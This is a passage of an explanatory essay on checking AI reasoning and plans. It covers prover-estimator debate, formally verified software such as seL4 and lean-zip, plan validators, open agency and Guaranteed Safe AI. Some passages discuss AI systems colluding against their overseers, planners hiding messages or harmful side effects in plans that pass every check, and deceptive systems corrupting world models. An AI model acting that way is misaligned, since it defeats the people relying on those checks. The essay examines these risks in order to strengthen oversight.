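*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the false step. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is true and one for each subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides it into further subclaims. In the last round, a human judges whether the remaining claim is true.

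The prover gains points if the estimator's figure was wrong in the direction the prover named and loses points if it was wrong in the other, with the number of points depending on the size of the error. In the earlier rounds, before there is a human verdict, the rules compare the estimator's figure for a claim with what its figures for the subclaims imply. The prover also gets a reward at the start that depends on how likely the estimator considers the prover's answer.

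In the example of 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, the estimator gives each step 99% and the whole argument 0% if neither system has information about which step is false. These estimates are consistent because the estimator also reports how the mistakes are correlated, which the table left out. The prover might pick a step at random and claim that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens in 99 cases out of 100, and loses 0.99 if the step is false, so its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. It could do better only if it had more information than the estimator about where the mistake is.

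Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy the prover uses, the estimator can produce figures that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. They also prove a limit on how much more computing the estimator needs than the prover, which includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a number with 91 digits for 100. So the prover has to split its argument into a few pieces at a time, over several rounds.

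These rules make some correct arguments harder to defend. Suppose all 100 steps are right, but the estimator again puts the number of errors at exactly one, and so gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the whole argument a 0% chance. Each step's figure is now only one percentage point too low, so the honest prover gains very little by pointing this out, even though the figure for the whole argument should be 100%.

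For this reason, the honest prover is sure of an advantage only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if ten of those 40 are wrong. If exactly ten are wrong, and any ten are equally likely to be the wrong ones, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If each study has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, because the conclusion can be certain to fail even when each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

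After d rounds, the honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With three rounds, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100. Training an AI system on such a small difference would take an impractical number of debates. All of these guarantees concern averages over many debates. Training will reward correct answers on average if the systems learn to play well, but the verdict in any particular debate may still be wrong.

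An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the estimator can still defeat it. But honest provers are at a disadvantage if their only argument is unstable. Most mathematical proofs are unstable, since one false step can ruin them. A proof would be more stable if it had several ways to prove each lemma, which was Aschbacher's reason for trusting the classification. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using their method for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence, while debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean.

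An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem's proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. The paper also jokingly thanks Lean for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions. The July 2026 version reports no experiments with this form of debate. It recommends experiments with language models, such as training the estimator several times for each time the prover is trained, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent. It is not yet known how many of the arguments people care about are stable enough, or whether AI systems can learn to give estimates as good as the theory requires.

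### Checking every step instead

A kernel avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments because it checks every step, so nobody has to guess where the mistake is. It would reject the 100-step argument at the one false step. The debater who claimed that a large number was prime would have to supply a formal proof that neither half of the range contains a factor, and no such proof exists. An author can still try to exploit a bug in the kernel, but spreading a mistake over a long argument won't help.

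The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. Debate was meant for arguments too long to write out, so the debaters expand only the part in dispute. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is 20 levels deep, it has 10²⁰ smallest parts, and no kernel could check them all. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate without subclaims, which avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out everything in terms a person can judge. For a large computer program, the debaters would have to write documentation explaining every piece of code and answering every plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now call this a significant sacrifice.

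Turning an ordinary proof into a formal one also takes work. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Epistemic Value of Proof*, describe a common view that an ordinary proof is a sketch of a formal one. Its supporters disagree about whether filling in the sketch is routine or takes creativity. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022) argues that it takes creativity. The 20 work-years spent on Flyspeck support that, as does the new result that Axiom's system had to prove to complete the classification. AI agents have since made the work much faster, but it still isn't routine, because they too had to find arguments that the literature left out.

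Formal proof also requires definitions and axioms, and many arguments have none. One problem in Barnes and Christiano's debates was about icebergs. Before a kernel could check an answer, someone would have to write down the relevant physics as axioms, and the kernel would accept a valid deduction even if it relied on a false law of buoyancy.

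## Proved software in use

Axioms are easier to write for a computer than for a natural object such as an iceberg, because engineers design processors to follow written rules. Programmers have therefore been able to prove programs correct and then run them, in one case for more than fifteen years. Of the cases that have been tested, proved programs are the nearest to a midpoint between a theorem and a plan, because their proofs are as strict as any in mathematics but they run on real machines and networks, which may not behave as the proofs assume.

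A correctness proof establishes that, if certain assumptions hold, a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program has to do. A proved program can still fail its users if the specification leaves out something they need or if an assumption is false. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even then, the proof might assume that the computer has enough memory for the list, which is false if the list is long enough.

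### The proof of seL4

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. It is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel, but designers try to keep both small because a fault in either can undermine everything that relies on it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel does exactly what its specification describes.

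The kernel, seL4, had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives the processor instructions directly. It could be this small because drivers, file systems and other services run outside it as ordinary programs. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, according to *seL4*, an overview by one of the kernel's creators (Heiser, 2026).

The team described seL4 at three levels of detail. An abstract specification sets out what each system call (a program's request to the operating system) does. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code that runs. The team used Isabelle, the proof assistant that handled Flyspeck's tame graphs, to prove that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. One description refines another if it allows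 only behavior that the other also allows.

Suppose a specification allows an operating system to run any waiting program next. Code that always picks the program that has waited longest refines this specification, but so does code that keeps picking the same program while the others wait forever. If users want every program to get a turn, the specification has to require it.

The team proved refinement one step at a time. They showed that whenever the code and the specification are in matching states and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which the two match again. Repeating this argument shows that the two always match if they matched at the start. The boot code has to put seL4 into that starting state, and the team left its roughly 1,200 lines unproved.

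The model lets programs running on seL4 do anything with the memory they can access, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash seL4 or send it into an infinite loop.

Designing and coding seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. It was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, more than 20 for each line of C. Heiser says the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines.

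One reason seL4 took so much work to verify is that it is hard to check in parts. The proof goes function by function, but the functions share data. If a list needs correct links in both directions, the team has to show that no function in seL4 can break them. The team proved more than 150 invariants, facts that hold before and after every system call, and this took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof. A later feature added less than 5% to the code but undermined so many invariants that re-verifying seL4 took about a person-year.

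Heiser estimates that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. If a program split cleanly into ten equal modules, each would take a hundredth of the effort of verifying the whole, so all ten would take a tenth. He calls this tenfold reduction highly optimistic, and seL4 has little to gain from being split up because its functions depend so heavily on one another.

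Before the team began proving seL4's C code in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed seL4 or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no device needed attention, but the code checked for a null value.

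Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call this a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is easier to reason about, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the specification enforces properties users care about, such as control over which programs can access which data.

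### What happened to the assumptions

The table lists the main assumptions from 2009, their current status according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, and problems people have found since then.

| Assumption in 2009 | Status now | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | A tool proves this for some processors and settings | The compiler GCC 14.2 mistranslated one system call on RISC-V processors |
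| The assembly code is correct, including the switch from one program to another | Still an assumption | On some Arm processors, one program could overwrite a value in a register that another was using |
| The code manages the processor's caches correctly | Still an assumption | On some Arm processors, a program could crash seL4 |
| The boot code is correct | Still an assumption | Small defects |
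| The hardware behaves as the model describes | Still an assumption | Processors leak information in ways the model leaves out |

The project dropped its assumption that the compiler was correct by using a separate tool to prove that the finished machine code does the same thing as the C code. This avoided having to prove anything about the compiler itself, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Flyspeck similarly checked each answer from its linear programming software instead of trusting the software.

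The cache problem shows how an assumption can fail while the proof remains valid. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026), a program could ask seL4 to perform a cache operation on a block of memory that no longer had an address. seL4 didn't check for this, so the processor raised a fault while running seL4's own code, and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had the problem, including those with proofs. To cause the crash, a program needed several permissions that the project's standard frameworks don't give their components.

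In the proof's model, cache operations have no effect on how seL4 behaves, so the proof didn't require a check before running one. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that this part of the model was accurate only if seL4 used the operations correctly, and seventeen years later it turned out that seL4 hadn't always done so.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, although people have found small defects in every class of unverified code. If the proof is valid, any departure from the specification must come from a false assumption, so the count of defects in verified code should stay at zero even if users' systems fail. The cache crash, for example, is attributed to a false assumption, although the repair added a check that seL4 itself had lacked. Somebody choosing an operating system would also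 want to know how often verified versions have failed for any reason.

A better test is to compare versions of seL4 with and without proofs, since the same people wrote both. The July release also fixed a much worse fault in an unverified version for x86 processors, which let an attacker run any code with seL4's full privileges. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* fixed another fault in unverified x86 versions, present from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0. That fault let certain programs crash the system and broke the isolation that verified versions provide. The comparison isn't perfect, because the unverified versions also have extra features that are hard to get right, such as running on several processor cores. Heiser says the proofs still apply to only one core.

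The hardest assumption to remove is that the hardware behaves as modelled. In a July 2026 exchange about Linux security, Coopersmith (*Re*, 2026) pointed out that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, because processors did things that models of them left out. In those attacks, which became public in 2018, a processor starts work on instructions before it has determined whether they should run. It then discards the results but leaves traces in its caches, and another program can recover secrets by timing memory accesses.

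seL4's confidentiality proof covers only the ways of passing information that appear in its model, and the model has no timing. The seL4 Foundation states openly that the model is incomplete in this respect. Researchers are working on proofs that would cover timing, but software can't close every such channel. Sison (2026) recounts earlier tests in which x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing some of the internal state that programs leave behind, and sometimes no way to switch off the feature responsible. On those processors the assumption will stay false unless the manufacturer changes the design.

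### A compiler and three distributed systems

Outsiders have tested other proved programs more systematically. CompCert is a C compiler with a formal proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested it alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program.

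The researchers at first found errors in CompCert too, but none in its middle stages, which rearrange and optimize the program and where every other compiler had errors. Some of CompCert's errors were in the front end, which reads the source program before the proved part takes over and which had no proof at the time. Another came from CompCert's model of a PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction that didn't exist, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

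In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy report that they found 16 bugs in three proved systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, through code review and testing. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, for example to keep copies of the same data consistent. It has to cope with machines that fail and messages that arrive late or never, so its assumptions about the outside world matter more than a compiler's do.

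Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code that joined the proved part to the operating system, the files and the network. For instance, if a proof assumes each message arrives at most once but the network code can deliver a message twice, a server might carry out the same request twice, even though its proved part follows its rules. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate.

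These were research systems, and finding no protocol bugs doesn't mean that there are none. But protocols are easy to get wrong, because failures and delays can occur in so many sequences, and the researchers found plenty of errors elsewhere in the same programs. They also built a testing toolkit for the boundary between proved and unproved code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Ordinary tests aimed at the assumptions could therefore have found most of the errors.

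### A program that AI agents wrote and proved

AI agents can now write both a program and its proof. In early 2026, ten agents working on their own produced lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

That theorem alone would be a weak specification. A compressor that returned its input unchanged, with a matching decompressor, would satisfy it without saving any space. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker would send a specially made file. Other theorems about lean-zip cover its compression format and its error-detecting checksum.

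*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The tester told an agent running Claude to look for vulnerabilities, but first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code had been proved correct and give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it fail. It ran the code more than 105 million times over about 19 hours.

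It found two faults, both outside the proofs. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A 156-byte file could list the size of its compressed data as several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The standard unzip program first checks the listed size against the file's actual size.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but on a 64-bit machine the count goes back to 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and data from the file can overwrite other data in memory. This fault was in every version of Lean 4 at the time. It affected running programs rather than proof checking, and was separate from the bug in Lean's kernel behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

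The agent found no memory errors in the proved code. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it may seem, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even without proofs. The agent, which hadn't seen the theorems, credited Lean's type system. The proofs mainly rule out other errors, such as returning the wrong data, and a search for crashes is a poor way to find them.

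Auditors have begun to use AI on seL4 as well. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting some of the problems fixed in version 17.0.0, the release after July's. Version 17.0.0 fixed problems in unverified versions of seL4 and in code in verified versions that the proofs don't cover.

### Are the proofs worth having?

In all these cases the proofs seem to have removed the kinds of error they covered, and the errors people later found were in assumptions, specifications or unproved code. A sceptic could conclude that proving a program correct only moves the errors elsewhere. Defenders reply that far fewer errors remain and that people know where to look for them.

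The reply is strongest for seL4. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of ordinary code, which would give 10 to 30 in seL4's roughly 10,000 verified lines. Testing can find bugs, but the proof rules out every departure from the specification as long as its assumptions hold. A few people can review those assumptions. An auditor who trusts the proof can concentrate on a few hundred lines of assembly code, the boot code and a handful of claims about the hardware.

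Comparisons with Linux are less informative than they look. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel that let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. The kernel has more than 40 million lines, so this is about one flaw per 42,000 lines. At that rate, we would expect 10,000 lines of unproved code to contain about a quarter of a flaw, so finding none would not be surprising. The failure of hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to take over a drone running seL4 is also weak evidence, since they had little time and most attacks on any well-built system fail.

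The effort required also limits the gain. Klein and colleagues estimated that with their methods a team could build and prove a similar kernel in about eight person-years, twice what it usually takes to write one without a proof. That is reasonable for a small program that many products share, but few programs are like that. AI agents may greatly reduce the effort of proving software, as lean-zip suggests, though somebody still has to decide what to prove.

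seL4's developers continue to test it, running hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some tests cover the assumptions, such as the cache operations. Others exercise code that already has a proof, to find out whether the specification describes what the developers wanted. The dispute over which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI had solved was about a mismatch of this kind. Heiser points out that no proof can rule one out, because what people expect of a program is informal until somebody writes it down.

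## What carries over to plans

A plan is a list of actions meant to achieve a goal, such as keeping a hospital running through a power cut. To check a plan, people need a world model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes. If the model is formal, a program can use it to check the plan, much as a kernel checks a proof.

### Checking one action at a time

Planning researchers have had such a program for more than twenty years. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe their plan validator, which began as a tool for the third International Planning Competition. The competing programs produced over 5,000 plans, too many to check by hand. The competition described what each action requires and changes in a language called PDDL2.1. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) explain that defining the language's meaning gave everyone the same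 idea of a valid plan, which made it possible to write a validator.

Suppose somebody wants to change the filter in a water pipe. At the start the valve is open and the filter is old. The goal is an open valve and a new filter. In the model, nobody can change the filter while the valve is open.

| Action | What it requires | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | The valve is open | Valve closed, old filter |
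| Change the filter | The valve is closed | Valve closed, new filter |
| Open the valve | The valve is closed | Valve open, new filter |

A validator compares each action's requirement with the current state, then works out the next state. It then compares the final state with the goal. If the plan began with changing the filter, the validator would reject it at the first step, because the valve would still be open. The planner may have searched millions of sequences to find a plan that works, but the validator goes through the finished plan only once and doesn't need any information about the search.

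As with a proof, correctness carries forward one step at a time. If the model describes the starting state correctly and each action does what the model predicts, the plan ends in the state the validator calculated.

The method also works for actions that take time. *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, by Howey, Long and Fox, deals with plans in which several continuous activities affect each other. Exogenous events happen whatever the planner does, such as sunrise. Suppose a spacecraft's battery holds 20 units of energy and must never fall below 10. An instrument uses 8 units an hour for five hours, and after two hours the sun rises and the solar panels start adding 12 units an hour. The battery drops below 10 after an hour and a quarter and reaches 4 just before sunrise, so the plan is invalid. Someone who compared only the start and the end would miss this, because the battery ends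 with 16 units.

A kernel can check a late lemma before an early one, because checking a proof requires only the statements of the results it uses. To check a later action, a plan validator needs the state that the earlier actions produce. This difference matters when several people want to check parts of a plan separately.

### Two changes and one backup supply

A hospital's backup generators have 100 kW to spare. One team wants to connect a new scanner and another wants to connect a server room, each of which draws 60 kW. The teams send their proposals to different reviewers. Each reviewer correctly finds that 60 kW is within the spare capacity, and approves. During the next power cut, the two additions draw 120 kW and overload the generators by 20 kW.

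This problem differs from the mismatched lemmas that can spoil a proof, because both of the hospital's reviewers used the same fact, that there was 100 kW to spare, and it was true when each of them used it.

Two rules of ordinary logic make it safe to check lemmas separately. Write Γ ⊢ C if the conclusion C follows from a list of premises Γ. The rules are:

- contraction: if Γ, A, A ⊢ C, then Γ, A ⊢ C;
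- weakening: if Γ ⊢ C, then Γ, B ⊢ C for any further premise B.

Contraction means that one copy of a premise is as good as two, so an author can cite a lemma any number of times. Weakening means that new premises never undo an old conclusion, so a lemma proved in chapter 2 still holds no matter what chapters 3 and 4 add.

Neither contraction nor weakening is safe for the hospital. The scanner and the server room each need 60 kW of backup power, so together they need 120 kW. Contraction would merge these two identical requirements into one, leaving only 60 kW. Weakening fails because an action can change the conditions for the next one. The generators can support the scanner now, but not after someone connects the server room.

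Each reviewer assumed, without writing it down, that nobody else would use the spare power, and that assumption was really at fault rather than ordinary logic. If they had written it down, the two approvals would have contradicted each other. It also helps to put a time on each fact. "The generators have 100 kW to spare" may be false by lunchtime, but people can keep citing "The generators had 100 kW to spare at 9 a.m." because it stays true. Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, published in 1987, instead restricts both rules, so that an argument can normally use a premise only once.

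There are two practical ways to repair the check. One is to track the state, as a validator does. Once the scanner is counted, 40 kW of spare power remains, so the server room fails its check. But the second reviewer has to wait for the first one's result, and has to check the second proposal again whenever the first changes.

The other way is to give each team a power budget. If the budgets add up to no more than 100 kW and every team keeps to its own, the total is safe, and the reviewers can again work separately. With budgets of 50 kW each, both of these proposals fail. Budgets also rule out some safe combinations, such as 70 kW and 20 kW, which would fit within the supply even though 70 kW is over budget.

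Both repairs work only if somebody has identified backup power as a shared resource. If the scanner and the server room also share a cooling pipe that isn't in the model, even a perfect check of the electricity won't reveal it. Searching for such connections is a lot of work, since 50 changes form 1,225 pairs and some problems appear only when three or more changes combine. The seL4 team faced a smaller version of this problem. Their kernel's functions shared data, but the team could read all the code that used it.

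### What people still have to judge

After a kernel accepts a proof, people still have to check the formal statement, which may take only a few minutes. They have to judge the goal and the whole world model after a validator accepts a plan. The hospital's model would have to list every device on the backup supply, how much power each one draws, how long the generators take to start and how much fuel they have.

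Such a model can also go out of date. Unlike a definition of "prime number", which only has to be confirmed once, a list of devices that was right on Monday may be wrong by Friday. The goal needs just as much care. If it is only that no patient in the building loses power, a plan that sends all the patients home would meet it.

The two kinds of checking also leave different kinds of doubt. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in the validity of each of a proof's 50 steps. Each step either is valid or isn't, so a second reader can reduce the doubt. If the second reader catches 90% of invalid steps, never rejects a valid one, and finds nothing wrong, the chance that all 50 steps are valid rises from 61% to 95%.

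Suppose that an action in a plan has a 99% chance of working, because one generator in a hundred fails to start. Checking the plan again may show that this figure is wrong, but if it is right, more checking won't make the generator more reliable. If a plan needs 50 such actions to work and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

To improve on that, the planner has to change the plan. If the hospital can try each action a second time, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance rises to 99.5%. This works only if a failure is noticeable and harmless, and if the same flood or empty fuel tank wouldn't make both attempts fail.

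Three other features of plans affect how people can check them. If a plan calls for different actions in different circumstances, people need to check every branch, and ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 branches. An irreversible action, such as releasing a new organism into the wild, has to pass its check beforehand, because nobody can undo it if the model was wrong. But people can watch a plan while it runs and correct the rest of it when something unexpected happens.

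### Many planners, many critics

Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, makes monitoring and correction central to his "open agency" model. He contrasts it with the usual picture of advanced AI as one agent that forms its own plans, perhaps secretly, and carries them out. In an open agency, people give a goal to several AI systems that generate plans. Other systems criticize the plans and help people choose one. Still others carry out the chosen plan in small actions, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors report what happens so people can revise the plan.

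These are roles, and Drexler allows a very capable AI system to fill any of them. He has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organizations already separate planning from doing and auditing. He thinks a single agent may be fine for driving a car, which needs faster decisions. Plans in an open agency have to be understandable at least to the systems that carry them out. People can reject a badly explained plan, and most plans get discarded anyway.

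Two parts of this arrangement address the problems above. Budgets limit how much of a shared resource any action can use, and small actions give people more chances to notice that the model was wrong. Drexler claims only that it makes imperfect methods of aligning AI more effective and their failures less catastrophic. He also says people would still have to deal with dangerous AI agents outside the arrangement, which might require more coordination than they can achieve.

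This works only if the critics are independent. Two AI systems with the same training might overlook the same flaw, just as two referees can miss the same error. The systems might also collude against the people they work for. Defenders of the model reply that such collusion is fragile under conditions that are easy to set up, but separating the roles doesn't by itself guarantee those conditions.

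### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, not just good critics. This requires a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that a harmful event never happens in the model, or an upper limit on its probability. When neither is possible, it can be an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

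They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long record of success may stop being a guide. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, people might get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and the old failure rate would no longer apply. They use bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas less than 0.4% now fail per decade.

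The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include every potential future effect of the AI system and its surroundings that is relevant to the specification. In the hospital example, a model that left out the shared generators or the cooling pipe would break this rule, but the rule provides no way to find out that something is missing.

Dalrymple outlined a similar scheme earlier, under the name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He has since described that draft as largely outdated, but he still counts his later programme, Safeguarded AI, as an open agency architecture. The main difference from Drexler's version is that a verifier does part of the work Drexler gives to critics.

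### Can anyone write the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will get strong guarantees of this kind about the physical world in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules. The same difficulty appears on a much smaller scale when software has been proved correct under assumptions that turn out to be false.

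Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. Their proof didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites puts software at roughly 20% of the risk. If that is right, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

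The threats that worry people most would be harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, you would have to simulate a whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. You would also need data about the body's starting condition. Google's scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

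Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares what such a proof about DNA would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to build formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Some of Dickson's examples involve stronger guarantees than the proposals require. A commenter on his essay pointed out that a DNA synthesizer might only need a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens, which is far easier to specify than "harmless DNA". Agustín Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's claim that advocates expect a 0% failure rate, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm if someone can calculate it.

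Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the fullest answer. She agrees that the guarantees apply to a model and that no model is perfect. But she says a model can be useful without being exact, as long as everything in it is true. For example, it can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. In the hospital, it would mean assuming that every device always draws its maximum power. The reviewers would reject some safe changes, but they wouldn't approve an overload.

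Ammann applies this to viruses. She says you can show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. You pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, model how the two interact in a tiny patch of cell membrane, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the demand for complete simulations. It helps less with effects the model leaves out, because a limit is sound only for what it covers. Dickson had mentioned that somebody could also do harm by using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to insert a DNA sequence directly into a human cell. A check of how viruses enter cells doesn't cover that route. The modellers have to think of it themselves, as the hospital's reviewers had to think of the cooling pipe.

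Ammann's second line of defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If the observations stop matching the model, a simpler and more cautious backup takes over. One design she describes, the black-box simplex architecture, makes this easier to verify because nobody has to prove that the advanced AI system will always be safe. At each moment, the verifier only has to show that over the next couple of steps the system will stay in a condition from which the backup can return it to safety. If it can't, the backup takes control at once.

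In the hospital, a cautious engineer might allow both connections if an automatic switch can disconnect the server room before the generators overload. The engineer then has to check the switch and the next few seconds, instead of everything that staff might plug in over the next year. The design needs a working backup and enough time to use it, and it can't help once an irreversible action has started to go wrong.

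Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and not another with a hidden fault. In reply, Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the research programme's thesis of May 2026, describes this as still an open problem.

The two sides disagree most about what AI will contribute. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but saw little sign that it would help with modelling and specification until it was so advanced that the help would come too late. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 confirm that AI can help with proofs, but they provide little evidence about modelling and specification, because no agent had to find out what the world was like. Ammann expects AI systems to suggest parts of a model and to look for counterexamples that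 expose gaps. She doesn't want them to write the whole model, because a mistaken or deceptive system could then put its own errors into the model that is supposed to catch them.

### When the planner knows more than the checkers

In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting a hard problem among workers who each see only one piece. Much of the difficulty is in finding pieces that can be handled separately, and anyone who could do that well would already understand most of the problem.

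The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem partly answers Wentworth's objection. Agents divided the work into almost 30,000 pieces, but every piece had an exact formal statement. A plan can be divided as cleanly only if the description of each part lists everything that part shares with the others. Budgets for power, money and time do this for resources people already know about. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar plans, where finding out what the parts share is most of the work.

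Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A system smarter than its overseers considers options they would never think of, so the overseers can't foresee everything its plans will do. He also argued that no plan is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems.

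This objection also applies to a formal verifier, since its world model contains only what people, or systems they trust, have put there. If the planner knows of a harmful effect that isn't in the model, it can choose actions that pass every check and still produce that effect. An obfuscated argument in debate at least contains a false step, whereas every step of such a plan could be correct according to the model.

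Ammann accepts a limit of this kind. She aims the approach at AI systems that are too dangerous to let loose but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles without experiments. She also restricts it to subjects that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic. This includes electrical grids and supply chains but excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals decide. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anybody could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and how much of the useful work would remain if the method left psychology out.

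Ammann proposes a way to stop a planner from hiding a message or a side effect in its choice of plan. The verifier would accept a plan only with a proof that no other plan meets the requirements. The planner could then only give that plan or refuse to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Because few practical problems have a single acceptable plan, she also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much choice the planner has.

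So Ammann and Yudkowsky disagree less about very advanced AI than it first seems. She doesn't claim that her method would contain a system that understands physics better than its overseers. She thinks weaker systems, working on grids, supply chains and secure software, could do enough good to make the method worthwhile. Yudkowsky's argument implies that anything so limited won't prevent the main danger. Both views also depend on how dangerous later systems will be and how well people can prepare for them, not only on facts about plan checking.

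### ARIA's change of course

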